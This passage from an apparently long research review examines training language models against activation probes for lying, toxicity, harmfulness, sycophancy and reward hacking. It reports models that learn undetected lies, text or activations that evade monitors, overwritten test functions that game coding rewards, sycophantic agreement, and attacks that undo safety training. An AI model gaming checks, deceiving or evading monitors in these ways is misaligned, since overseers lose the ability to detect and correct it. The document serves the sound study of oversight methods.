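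A more serious problem is that sensitivity depends on the kind of lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues had models write their own deceptive replies. Most came from models instructed to deceive, and the detector separated these from truthful replies almost perfectly. But it flagged 9 per cent of the lies that the 8-billion-parameter model told without instruction, and 2 per cent of those from the 70-billion-parameter model. Many of these uninstructed lies were subtle, and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful reply did, so the low detection rate may partly reflect how the replies were labelled. If most of the shortfall is real, a detector with a rated sensitivity of 95 per cent could be far below the 60 to 75 per cent threshold for the lies a developer most wants to prevent.

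Detectors also transferred imperfectly between datasets. One trained on a different set of lies kept undetected deception about as low as the original detector did, but for the Qwen models it flagged more than 30 per cent of truthful replies at a sensitivity of 90 per cent. The extra false alarms would send many honest replies to the expensive labellers, removing much of the benefit of using a detector.

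### Evasive text and obfuscated activations

In all of these results, "undetected" refers to the original model's activations. Both teams took the replies that the trained model had written, ran them through the untouched starting model, and applied the detector there. The score is therefore

g( f₀(x, y) ),

where x is the prompt, y is the reply, f₀ is the original network up to the probed layer and g is the detector. The trained weights appear nowhere in this expression, so the evasion that Cundy and Gleave found is evasive text.

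Training can reward obfuscated activations only if the detector reads the model being trained. The score is then g( f_θ(x, y) ), where θ stands for the current weights, so it can fall even when the reply remains the same lie, word for word. Coding-task experiments that include such a probe in the reward are open to both failures. In DolusChat training, only the text could affect the reward. The trained model's activations may have shifted as a side effect, but the reward did not depend on whether they hid a lie.

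The practical difference is large, because the unchanged detector may still help against evasive text. Many of the lies from the GRPO model in the second row of the table scored just under the threshold and well above truthful replies, so a lower threshold would have caught some of them, with more false alarms. If the activations have changed, moving the threshold may not help.

To tell the two apart, a researcher can hold the text fixed, pass the same lies through the original and the trained model, and compare the detector's scores. Fel and colleagues set out a sequence of further checks for a trained model:

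- reuse the original probe;
- refit a linear probe at the same layer;
- refit a nonlinear probe at that layer;
- look at other layers;
- use a separate model to judge the input or output.

If the original probe fails and a refitted linear one succeeds, the information is still present but has moved to another direction. Reading the trained model's replies with the original model cannot establish what is readable inside the trained model.

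For the second check, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a new detector on the activations of the trained models, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, and recalculated the rates of undetected deception. The new rates differed from the earlier ones by no more than the variation between runs. The new detector was no better at catching lies that escaped the original one, and the trained models' activations had not become harder to read. Because a refitted detector would pick up the information even if it had moved to a new direction, this result doesn't show whether the original detector would still work on the trained models.

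These studies also provide little evidence about the pathway that produces a lie. The detector uses a representation of the finished reply, which may differ from whatever led the model to write it. If a model trained with a 95 per cent detector stops lying, training might have weakened the computation that produces lies, or left it intact and added something that usually overrides it. Deception rates and detector scores would look the same in both cases. Steering the trained model along the original direction might help to distinguish them, since an intact computation should be easier to reactivate.

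## Experiments where gradients pass through the probe

The lie detector in the DolusChat experiments read only the original network, so the trained model could improve its score only by writing different text. A developer who adds the probe's score to the loss and differentiates through it lifts that restriction. For a probe that outputs p = σ(z), with z = w·h + b, the derivative with respect to the activations is

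∂p/∂h = p(1 − p)·w

Back-propagation carries this derivative into the trainable weights below the probe. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda writes that this option gives "strong gradient signals on how to break it".

These experiments are therefore the most direct test of whether training can defeat a probe, but they are also a harsh one. A probe that fails here might still be useful in reinforcement learning, where the optimiser would have to find the same way around the probe by trial and error.

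### Lowering the score without changing the replies

In the two-component example from the first section, activations averaged (3, 1) for flattering replies and (1, 1) for plain ones. A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = −2 gives these averages scores of +1 and −1. If training subtracts 3 from the first component of every activation, the scores become −2 and −4, and the probe flags nothing. The model can still write the same replies if a later layer adds the 3 back. Every score falls by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUROC are unchanged, even though the probe's threshold no longer works.

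A commenter on *No, detached linear probes won't save us*, a forum post about probes in reinforcement learning, gives a more general construction. Ignoring normalisation, multiplying every weight matrix that reads from the residual stream by a matrix A, and every matrix that writes to it by A⁻¹, changes the directions inside the network but not its outputs. If a penalty is differentiated through a frozen probe, training favours any such change that lowers the probe's score.

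Researchers therefore have to measure three outcomes separately. The model may evade the probe, so that the probe's score falls but an independent judge rates the replies as bad as before. The behaviour may change, so that the judge rates the replies as better. A refitted probe may also still detect the property, which can happen whether the model has evaded the original probe or really changed its behaviour.

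### A toxicity penalty during training on toxic text

Wehner and Fritz intended their penalty for cases where a developer wants a model to learn the information in an unfiltered scrape of social media without becoming more toxic. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, in a version without alignment training, on 10,000 toxic comments from online discussions. The probe was a logistic regression fitted on 500 of the model's own replies. After training, they had the model reply to 100 new toxic comments and used a separate text classifier to count the toxic replies.

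Ordinary fine-tuning raised the toxicity rate from 0.22 to 0.38, and fine-tuning with the probe penalty raised it to 0.35. The difference of 0.03 has a standard error of about 0.07, treating the two samples as independent. Wehner and Fritz used only one random seed per condition and warn that the results are noisy. A separate run without the penalty ended at 0.40.

A stronger penalty did not clearly help. In training runs with ten probes, three ways of combining their scores, and λ raised from 1 to 1,000, toxicity rates ranged from 0.32 to 0.42 with no consistent trend. The most successful method, which cycled through the probes one at a time, averaged 0.35.

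The form of the penalty may explain this. The penalty applied the probe to activations averaged over all the tokens in a training batch, so a uniform shift could satisfy it. When p is small, p(1 − p) is close to e^z, so a further drop of about 7 in z cancels a thousandfold increase in λ. The task loss also still rewarded toxic text. The penalised model predicted held-out toxic comments almost as well as the unpenalised one, with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 33.4 against 33.3.

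In Wehner and Fritz's DPO runs, probes labelled the pairs in two conditions and the text classifier labelled them in a third. The table gives the AUROC of three kinds of probe on the trained models: the probes used in training, held-out probes fitted before training but not used in it, and probes retrained afterwards.

| Training | Toxicity rate | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
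|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, no penalty | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| SFT, one-probe penalty | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| SFT, ten-probe penalty | 0.35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DPO, classifier labels | 0.11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one-probe labels | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten-probe labels | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

In the supervised runs, probes could still detect toxicity. The single probe used as a penalty lost about 0.03 AUROC relative to ordinary fine-tuning, and retrained probes lost none. Wehner and Fritz think that training lowered the probe's scores for both toxic and non-toxic replies, and that resetting the threshold would therefore restore much of the accuracy.

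DPO cut toxicity from a starting rate of 0.23, but this doesn't show that labelling with a probe works better than differentiating through it, because the training incentive also changed. The supervised model was trained on toxic comments, while DPO trained the model to prefer the less toxic replies.

The drop to 0.770 after DPO with classifier labels is harder to explain. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model trained on probe-labelled pairs has to keep the features that separate preferred from rejected replies. But the DPO loss contains no probe score in any of these runs, and the probes were trained on labels from the same text classifier, so the probe-labelled and classifier-labelled pairs probably overlapped a good deal. Chance could account for much of the gap, since there was only one seed and few toxic replies were left after training.

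### Frozen and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, by Libon, Panfilov and colleagues, directly compares frozen and updated probes. For harmfulness, they began with two models that readily help with dangerous requests: Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that they had "abliterated" by removing the directions that produce refusals.

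1. They fitted a probe on layer 19, using the activations at each token of replies that a public dataset labels as harmful or safe.
2. At each step the model wrote replies to eight harmful and eight benign prompts, and the probe gave every token of these replies a score z, positive for harmful.
3. The probe loss was a hinge loss with a margin of 1. In its simplest form this is max(0, 1 + z), which is zero for any token that scores −1 or less. Tokens that are already safely below the boundary therefore get no further push.
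4. A KL penalty on ordinary, benign exchanges anchored the rest of the model's behaviour. Gradients from both terms then updated a LoRA adapter.
5. After each step they left the probe frozen, updated it or, in a third version, discarded it and fitted a new one from scratch.

The KL anchor is needed because the probe loss doesn't penalise incoherent text. The forum post *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique* describes a small experiment with a similar loss, in which Llama 3.1 8B quickly lost the ability to write coherently without the KL term.

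Libon and colleagues also replaced the single probe with a set of sixteen. A token counts as safe only if it falls on the safe side of all sixteen boundaries. The safe region is therefore a polytope, a many-sided shape that can fit a concept no single boundary captures. In the version shown below, a small nonlinear network processes the activations before the probes are applied.

The table gives harm scores on 40 new harmful prompts. The judge, StrongREJECT, rates how much usable help a reply gives, from 0 to 1. Each AUROC is for a linear probe that Libon and colleagues fitted from scratch after training, at the layer where the probe worked best.

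| Probe used in training | Mistral: harm | Mistral: AUROC | Llama: harm | Llama: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| One, frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| One, updated | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| One, retrained each step | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Sixteen, frozen | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Sixteen, updated | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.87 |

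When the probes were frozen, the probe loss fell to zero, but behaviour improved only a little, and harm scores during training stayed above 0.40 for both models. The activations shifted much as they did in the two-component example. Activations for harmful and benign replies moved together along −w until the harmful ones crossed the probe's boundary, and the two groups remained as easy to separate as before.

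A uniform shift in the activations doesn't work against an updated probe, because refitting moves the boundary with them. The model can then lower the loss either by representing harmful text so much like safe text that no linear probe can tell them apart, or by writing replies that resemble safe ones. The AUROC barely changed, which suggests that the models mostly did the latter.

Updated probes also rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training. Some of this rotation could come from how the probes are fitted rather than from a change in how the models represent harmfulness, because many quite different directions can classify the same examples well in a space with thousands of dimensions. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten probes to the same unchanged model on different samples, and these had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees.

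Refitting seems to matter more than the number of probes. Sixteen updated probes beat one in the table, but when Libon and colleagues varied the number from 1 to 64 on Mistral, the trade-offs between safety and general ability largely overlapped. Replacing the hinge loss with cross-entropy also made little difference. Small gaps in the table are weak evidence, since the Llama model trained with one updated probe scored 0.22 in one evaluation and 0.35 in a second on the same prompts. A 2026 conference abstract, *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, reports the same pattern for frozen, updated and reinitialised probes. It adds little independent support because its design is so similar that it may describe an earlier stage of the same project.

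Updated probes succeeded in a setting where no part of the loss rewarded harmful replies and the KL anchor applied only to benign exchanges. The models already complied with harmful requests when training began, and they could stop without much increase in the loss. Wehner and Fritz's supervised model, by contrast, could avoid toxic text only by doing worse on its task. A developer whose preference labels reward flattery faces the same trade-off. Neither team combined an updated probe with data that reward the unwanted behaviour, so these results don't show what would happen in that case.

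### What the models wrote instead

A reply can have a low harm score without being good, because a low score means only that the reply is of no use to someone with bad intentions. After training with updated probes, at most 1 per cent of the selected models' replies to harmful prompts were explicit refusals. Some replies answered a safer question without saying so, as when the Llama model treated a request about bombs as a request for a recipe. Others looked compliant but contained nothing usable, such as a script built from placeholder functions. A large share, especially from Mistral, was disrupted text. For example, when asked for a strategy for posting fake customer reviews, the Llama model wrote an introductory sentence and then counted upwards from one.

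One category was sycophantic replies, which opened by praising the question and then turned to harmless content. Penalising one unwanted behaviour can evidently lead to another that the probe doesn't detect. DPO supplies a good reply in every pair, but the probe loss contains none, so any text that the probe scores as safe satisfies it. On Mistral, probe training balanced safety and ability better than DPO with fewer than 5,000 pairs, and about equally well at 5,000.

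Training did less damage to the models' handling of ordinary requests. The trained models fully or partly refused at most 6 per cent of 250 safe prompts worded to look dangerous. For each run, Libon and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the lowest harm score among those that kept at least 95 per cent of the starting model's average score on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following. Individual scores could fall further than the average. With one updated probe, for example, the Llama model's instruction-following score fell from 0.58 to 0.51.

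The results for honesty were more encouraging. They trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against probes on layers 20 to 35, fitted on examples of instructed deception. They tested it on MASK, a benchmark in which a model first states its belief in answer to a plain question and then faces pressure to say otherwise. The honesty score is the share of cases in which the answer under pressure doesn't contradict the stated belief. One prompt is a request for a forceful article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model invented a declassified memo and a whistleblower, while the model trained against sixteen probes wrote that the fossil evidence is overwhelming.

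Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, to 0.70 with sixteen nonlinear probes and to 0.75 with sixteen linear ones. The replies stayed coherent and on topic. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because Libon and colleagues used the same 100 test items to choose the most honest of up to 30 checkpoints and to measure its honesty. The gains were also uneven. With the single probe, honesty rose from 0.17 to 0.50 on requests for disinformation but stayed at 0.60 on questions about statistics.

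The two sets of experiments may have had different results because of what the models could already do. Qwen3-14B answered honestly in nearly half of the pressured cases before training, so the probe loss could strengthen a good response that was already common. Mistral and the abliterated Llama seldom refused anything, and pushing them away from harmful replies did not teach them to refuse. Running the same training on a model with its refusals intact would test this explanation.

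### What a refitted probe can establish

Researchers refitted classifiers after training well before the current work on language models. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained small networks to classify tweets while hiding the author's race, gender or age. They trained an adversary, in present terms an updated probe, to predict the attribute from the network's internal representation, and used the adversary's gradient, with its sign reversed, to train the network to make those predictions fail.

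The adversary's accuracy fell to around 50 per cent, which is chance. Elazar and Goldberg then trained a new classifier of the same design on the finished representations. When the main model had been trained to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, the new classifier identified the author's race 63.1 per cent of the time, compared with 71.5 per cent when there had been no adversary. Using a larger adversary, giving it more weight or using several at once helped somewhat, but none of these removed the information completely. A probe updated during training can therefore be at chance while the representations still contain information about the property, which can be detected only by training a new probe.

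Elazar and Goldberg wanted the information gone, so they saw a successful refit as a failure, whereas Libon and colleagues see it as a success because developers can go on monitoring the model. Their refitted probes reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, against 0.88 and 0.89 in the starting models, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, against 0.99. These results are relevant to the later argument over training on internals, since critics fear that such training will leave developers unable to read their models.

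The high values come from a narrow set of tests. The dishonesty probes were tested on the same kind of instructed deception they were fitted on. On MASK, where the models lie under pressure, a refitted probe scored only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards. Training barely lowered the score, but a monitor would have been weak there from the start. Honesty therefore improved on prompts where the probe ranks lies rather poorly. For harmfulness, the main test used text from an existing dataset, and another used replies from the base model. Neither shows whether a probe would catch harmful replies written by the trained model.

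Fifty updates may also be too few for subtler changes to appear. In Fel and colleagues' small network, an encoding that linear probes could barely read took 600 to 800 steps to form. Libon and colleagues found harmfulness readable at almost every layer throughout training, but it became harder to read at some later layers when they retrained the probe from scratch at each step. They leave open how well the method would work under stronger optimisation. Their largest model has 14 billion parameters, and Wehner and Fritz's has one billion.

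Readability is also weak evidence of what the network does with the information. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied how closely the directions found by probes match those the network uses. They show that probes fitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) exaggerate directions along which activations vary little and which correlate with the target only by accident. In a toy transformer and in Llama-2-7B, increasing regularisation made the probes' directions more faithful up to a point, then less faithful.

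This matters more when gradients pass through the probe. If w includes directions that the network doesn't use, training can move the activations along them without changing the replies. A probe whose direction the network uses to produce the behaviour would be harder to evade in this way, since moving the activations along it would change the replies. Neither fine-tuning study tested whether such probes keep working longer when frozen.

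Gradients through a probe can make a representation narrower even when the model has no incentive to hide from the probe. *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique* reversed the usual aim and trained Llama 3.1 8B to make its deception *easier* for a probe to detect. Detection improved on new examples from the training dataset, in which the model plays roles that tempt it to lie, but worsened on deception elicited by other prompts. A smaller LoRA adapter reduced this decline but didn't eliminate it. This was a hobby project on one model, but it suggests testing refitted probes on kinds of deception that the training didn't include.

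### Attacks on the trained models

Libon and colleagues tried to make the trained models comply again using two attacks. GCG automatically searches for a string of tokens that makes the model answer a harmful prompt. Prefilling starts the model's reply with a phrase that introduces step-by-step instructions. The Llama model trained against sixteen updated probes scored 0.07 under both attacks. Llama 3 8B Instruct with its normal safety training scored 0.10 under GCG and 0.59 under prefilling.

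Neither attack was adapted to the method. An attacker who knew about the probe training could search for inputs that undo its effect, so Libon and colleagues say their tests can't establish security. Other researchers have found that optimisation can evade fixed detectors that read activations.

Abliteration raised the harm score of the ordinary Llama model from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of models trained with updated probes by no more than 0.07. This difference is less surprising given that abliteration works by removing the directions behind refusals, and the models trained with updated probes hardly ever refuse explicitly.

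Further fine-tuning was far more damaging. Libon and colleagues trained four of the Llama models on 400 harmless conversations. The harm score of the model trained against sixteen updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, and the other three lost their safety too. The ordinary Llama model's score only went from 0.11 to 0.12. Probe training had apparently left the mechanism for harmful replies in place and added a small correction that unrelated training could overwrite. Libon and colleagues offer a similar explanation, which they haven't tested. Each model was the abliterated original with a LoRA adapter merged in, and they suggest that the new training overrode the adapter's small change.

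## Reinforcement learning experiments with a probe in the reward

In reinforcement learning, a developer can use a probe without giving the optimiser its gradient. Let r(y) be the ordinary reward for a reply y, and let g(f_θ(x, y)) be the probe's score on the activations of the model in training. Training aims to maximise the average of r − λg over the model's own replies. The exact gradient of that average is

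E[ (r − λg) · ∇log π_θ(y|x) ] − λ · E[ ∇g(f_θ(x, y)) ]

The left-hand expectation makes replies more likely in proportion to their net reward. The right-hand expectation lowers the probe's score on a reply without changing its text. The penalties in the previous section worked this way, but ordinary policy-gradient training omits the right-hand expectation.

Developers can use the probe's score in training in several ways. They can subtract it from the reward as a penalty before GRPO compares the reply with the rest of its group. They can also use it to scale the reward, which changes the resulting advantage, or to screen out flagged replies before the update.

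None of these options stops a model from finding replies that score well for the wrong reason. Suppose a model writes 16 attempts at a hard programming problem. Fifteen fail and score 0.5 for valid code, while one cheats without being flagged by the probe and scores 3.5. GRPO gives the cheating reply an advantage of about 3.9 and each honest failure about −0.26. The update makes the model slightly more likely to cheat in the way the probe missed. Cundy and Gleave's GRPO models learned to tell undetected lies by the same process.

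### A loophole in a coding task

Reward hacking is when a model earns reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of by doing the task. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) built a simple case in *Steering RL Training*, using the small open model Qwen3-4B and LeetCode programming problems. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will check the solution. If the model defines its own function with that name, its version replaces the real tests. A reply counts as a hack if it passes the model's tests but fails the real ones.

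Before training, Qwen hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 per cent of its replies. It found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps in every run. After 200 steps it hacked in 79 per cent of evaluations, and in another 14 per cent it solved the problem but overwrote the tests.

The probe was a logistic regression on layer 34, fitted to hacks and honest solutions from held-out problems. It had an AUROC of 0.99. The penalty for a flagged reply was 3.0, equal to the reward for a correct solution. During training the probe classified only about 80 per cent of replies correctly, yet hacking ended at 0 per cent. Wong, Engels and Nanda also simulated a monitor with 90 per cent accuracy by flipping a tenth of the true labels at random. With that monitor, hacking averaged 15 per cent.

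This looks like a win for the less accurate monitor, but each figure averages only three runs. None of the probe runs learned to hack and one of the simulated-monitor runs did, which chance could easily explain. The two monitors may also have made different mistakes. Here is the average reward for a hack when the monitor catches 90 per cent of hacks:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest failure earns 0.5, so hacking still earns more on average when the model can't solve a problem. With a penalty of 3.0, this is true for any monitor that misses some hacks, because a caught hack earns no less than an honest failure. Raising the penalty to 4.0 would lower the average reward for hacking to −0.1. A probe that caught every hack but wrongly flagged a fifth of honest replies would be less accurate overall than the simulated monitor, but it would leave nothing to gain from hacking.

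Penalties worked better than screening in these runs. The model learned to hack in one of three runs with probe screening and in two of three screened using Claude Haiku 4.5's judgements of the text. Across all monitors, hacking rose above 20 per cent in four screening runs and one penalty run. Screening reduced coding ability by about 2.3 percentage points less than penalties did at equal accuracy. But when a monitor flags most of a batch, the few hacks it misses can dominate what is left after screening. Inoculation prompts gave modest and variable protection.

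### Ten seeds and a less specialised probe

The December probe's training data included the hack it was meant to catch, an advantage developers often lack. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) instead trained a small nonlinear probe on layer 22 with unrelated examples of deception, sycophancy and deliberate underperformance. On the coding task, it had an AUROC of 0.84 for detecting hacks, caught 51 per cent of them and wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of other replies. The probe read the activations of the model being trained, and they ran 400 training steps with each of ten seeds.

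Most of the penalised runs still learned to hack, and coding performance ended slightly below that of the untrained model. The hacking is unsurprising because, at a detection rate of 51 per cent, a hack earns an average reward of about 1.97, while an honest attempt earns about 0.81 if the model solves a fifth of the problems. Training would therefore favour hacking even if the model never learned to evade the probe.

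It did learn to evade it, however. Wong and colleagues separated the two kinds of evasion by passing the same replies through the original and the trained model:

g(f_θ(x, y)) = g(f₀(x, y)) + drift

A fall in g(f₀) is a sign of evasive text, and negative drift is a sign of obfuscated activations. In every run with a probe penalty, the text began to evade the probe first, and the drift came only after hacking was common. The average drift was −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wong and colleagues took this measure from Taufeeque and colleagues. According to Wong and colleagues, that earlier work found such shifts when training optimised against the probe directly in the loss, while in their own runs an ordinary reward penalty was enough to produce them.

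The drift was largest at the monitored layer and smaller at layer 18. It was absent at layer 9 and slightly positive at layers 27 and 35. A late layer could therefore be undoing much of the change, as in the two-component example, although each layer had its own probe, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. It is less clear why drift arises at all, since the update contains no term that lowers the score of a fixed text. Strengthening the activations that produce low-scoring replies may also strengthen those activations in other replies.

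A probe fitted to hacks from the coding task did much better. Its data came from three earlier unmonitored runs, and when Wong and colleagues repeated those runs with the penalty, the model neither hacked nor drifted. With seven new seeds, the penalty still suppressed hacking, but the drift reached −0.32. The seeds mainly change the order of the training problems, so such a large effect is surprising, and three runs are too few to establish it.

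Drift can also occur when nothing looks wrong in the replies, so a developer watching only behaviour would miss it. In one run the model never hacked. A more sensitive version of the general probe flagged about 60 per cent of replies at first and almost none by the end of the 400 steps. Wong and colleagues then tested the probe on known hacks and found that its detection rate had fallen from 89 to 48 per cent.

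### How strongly to apply the probe

Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the probe's threshold and how its score entered training. They summarised each set-up by the average penalty in the first 20 steps, as a fraction of the other rewards. A larger fraction correlated with less hacking (−0.65) and, more weakly, with more negative drift (−0.24). In the strongest set-up, which made the penalty proportional to the score and twice the usual size, 40 per cent of runs collapsed into useless answers. Some models just printed "Hello, world!", because a wrong answer earns more reward if the probe doesn't flag it.

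Screening eliminated the drift. A dropped reply contributes nothing to the update, so the model gains less from lowering its probe scores than under a penalty. Some models still learned to hack with text that the probe missed. To preserve the probe, Wong and colleagues now recommend screening over penalties, which reverses the ranking from December. Screening still doesn't reliably prevent hacks. Even when they screened with the true labels, four of ten runs learned to hack, because a reply that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem didn't count as a hack and stayed in the update.

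Random errors did less damage than a real monitor's errors. Simulated monitors with 70 or 90 per cent accuracy matched or beat real probes and judges that were at least as accurate before training. Wong and colleagues conclude that a monitor's errors matter less when the model can't learn a pattern in them. The comparison isn't quite even, because the probe caught only 51 per cent of hacks, whereas a simulated monitor with 70 per cent accuracy catches 70 per cent.

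Easier problems reduced hacking with or without a monitor. Without one, every run learned to hack when the model could initially solve 20 per cent of the problems, but only 60 per cent of runs did when it could initially solve 49 per cent. Extending the runs on easier problems to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems hadn't merely delayed the hacking.

### Medical advice that rewards agreement

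A workshop paper from the same project, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), introduced a task closer to everyday sycophancy, and the November study examines it in more detail. Patients put real questions from a medical website to Qwen3-4B, followed by a leading question that suggests an answer. Half of the suggestions are right and half are wrong. One patient, for example, asks whether smoking actually strengthens the gums. A larger Qwen model compares the reply with a physician's answer and with the patient's suggestion:

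- a reply that matches the physician earns 1.0;
- a wrong reply that matches the patient earns 0.5;
- any other reply earns nothing.

Wong and colleagues describe sycophancy as a suboptimal strategy here because correct answers receive more reward, but it can be the better strategy for a weak model. When the patient's suggestion is wrong, answering independently yields more reward on average than agreeing only if the model has more than a 50 per cent chance of being right. Qwen's success rate on the standard training questions was about 25 per cent.

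The model learned to endorse wrong suggestions. It also told patients "You're absolutely right" more often and reassured them about their worries before answering, although the reward had no term for either. So rewarding agreement can also produce the validating language that Vennemeyer and colleagues traced to a separate direction.

For this task, Wong and colleagues fitted a sycophancy probe to replies written under system prompts that encourage sycophancy, following Chen and colleagues' persona-vector method. The probe transferred poorly to the medical replies, with an AUROC of 0.65. At the original threshold it detected 18 per cent of sycophantic replies, and using it as a penalty did not reduce sycophancy.

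They then lowered the threshold, used easier questions, and replaced the penalty with screening. Sycophancy fell 22.4 percentage points below the unmonitored level, to about the rate of a model trained without the loophole. Accuracy on questions without suggestions fell by 1.2 points. A text judge with a lower threshold, easier questions and a more capable model reduced sycophancy by 23.2 points with no loss of accuracy. Each change contributed in both cases.

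The result is striking for such a poor probe. At the lower threshold it caught 75 per cent of sycophantic replies but also flagged 48 per cent of the others. Removing the flagged replies therefore halves the ratio of sycophantic to other replies. At the original threshold the ratio would have fallen by only about 8 per cent. The easier questions also changed the incentive, because Qwen could answer 56 per cent of them correctly, so answering independently was the better strategy on average. Wong and colleagues set the threshold using labelled replies from the medical task itself, so a developer with no examples of the behaviour could not have copied the procedure exactly.

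The same changes barely helped a probe for hallucination, here meaning invented facts. In this third task the model writes short biographies, and the loophole is that the reward gives double weight to the amount of detail. Unmonitored training raised the detail score from 0.30 to 0.96 and cut the share of supported claims from 23 to 11 per cent. The original probe penalty made no difference. The revised probe set-up lowered the hacking rate by 9 points, while the revised text judge lowered it by 86.2. The probe had caught 68 per cent of hallucinations in its validation data but only about 30 per cent of those that emerged during training.

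An earlier workshop abstract for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* reported that better monitors cut hacking in these two tasks from 70–100 per cent to zero. The November version claims only that some interventions return hacking to its level before training, and adds that none removed it completely without reducing performance.

### Scaling the reward by a direction

In the coding experiments so far, hacking could still increase the reward if the threshold was miscalibrated. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used no threshold and instead compared each reply's score with the other replies' scores on the same problem. They used a similar LeetCode task, in which Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B could rewrite the test function.

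Both models went through the same three phases across five seeds. In roughly the first 10 steps, they often rewrote the tests but kept real checks, which their own solutions failed. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems. They then went back to rewriting the tests, replacing the checks with print statements that always succeed. A developer who stopped training during the middle phase would have concluded that the hacking had gone away by itself. When Wu and Tang limited the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each update, the models returned to hacking sooner. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, while the weaker Llama model did.

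To find a direction for hacking, Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences that contrast exploiting a measure with serving its purpose, none of them about code. Their "shortcut" direction separated hacks from other replies with an AUROC of 0.97, whereas directions for verbosity, formality and code style were close to chance. For each reply they computed z, the number of standard deviations by which its shortcut score exceeds the group's average. If z is positive, the reward r becomes

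r′ = r · (1 − α·σ(z)),

and GRPO then calculates advantages from the new rewards. An additive version uses r′ = r − αz instead.

With α = 1, a successful hack with a reward of 3.5 and one standard deviation above average still receives 0.94, more than an honest failure. With α = 2 it receives −1.62. At this setting the method reverses the reward's sign, although Wu and Tang describe it as discounting the advantage. This reversal probably explains why hacking in Phi-4-mini fell from 84.0 to 24.9 per cent when they raised α from 1 to 2. The additive version gives the same hack 1.5, so the model is still rewarded for hacking.

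| Training with the loophole | Phi-4-mini: hacking | Llama-3.2-3B: hacking |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Direction removed while the model writes | 72.3% | 53.4% |
| Additive penalty | 64.8% | 47.8% |
| Penalty from a text judge | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| Scaled reward | 24.9% | 15.1% |

The scaled reward also restored much of the models' coding ability. Phi-4-mini solved 12.0 per cent of test problems, compared with 1.2 per cent with no intervention and 15.2 per cent after training without the loophole. Hacking fell from 79.0 to 18.1 per cent in Qwen3-4B.

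The score is relative, so if every reply in a group is a hack, the ones with below-average scores keep their full reward. Training then favours the hacks that the direction detects least well. Wu and Tang checked that the direction was stable and found cosine similarities of at least 0.99 between the starting model and models after RL. But they trained those models without the penalty, so the check doesn't show whether the penalty itself causes drift. As published, the method reads the score at the last token of the prompt, where the activations would be identical for every reply to that prompt and z would always be zero. Wu and Tang presumably used the end of the reply instead.

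### Rewarding corrections with a frozen reader

Drift can't raise the reward if the probe reads the original model's activations, as it did when Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to deal with its own false claims. One probe finds the factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates how likely each is to be false. If that likelihood is high, the model chooses whether to maintain, correct or retract the claim and writes a short follow-up. A reward probe then scores the follow-up. The total reward multiplies that score by scores for legibility and relevance, which the original model assigns as a text judge, so text that scores well on the probe but reads badly would get a low reward.

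After 360 steps, the complete system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model. That figure combines three effects:

- 10 points come from the trained model making fewer false claims to begin with;
- 35 points come from inserting corrections into the answer as the model writes it, after which it makes fewer mistakes;
- 13 points come from the corrections and retractions resolving individual claims.

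Only the 10 points measure a change in the model's unaided writing. At test time, the system also used the reward probes again to pick the best of 32 follow-ups. Inserting corrections helps even without RL. Prasad and colleagues found that it gave a 24.9 per cent reduction when the original model wrote the corrections. The trained model's answers contained about 63 checkable claims on average, the same as before training, so it didn't get its 10 points by saying less.

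The reward probes selected follow-ups equally well when they read the trained model instead of the original. Hollinsworth and colleagues had refitted their detector, so this is a more direct test of whether an existing probe still works after training, though the test used only one seed. Prasad and colleagues take the result as a sign that changing behaviour was easier than changing representations. Their set-up can't really compare the two, because a change in representation could affect the reward only by changing the text. Prasad and colleagues accept that stronger optimisation might still produce text that evades the probe.

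### A probe as the whole reward

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used a probe as the only reward. The model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their linear probe read the activations at the end of the model's reasoning and predicted whether the answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.98. When they used it to choose among 16 attempts, accuracy rose by 12.1 percentage points.

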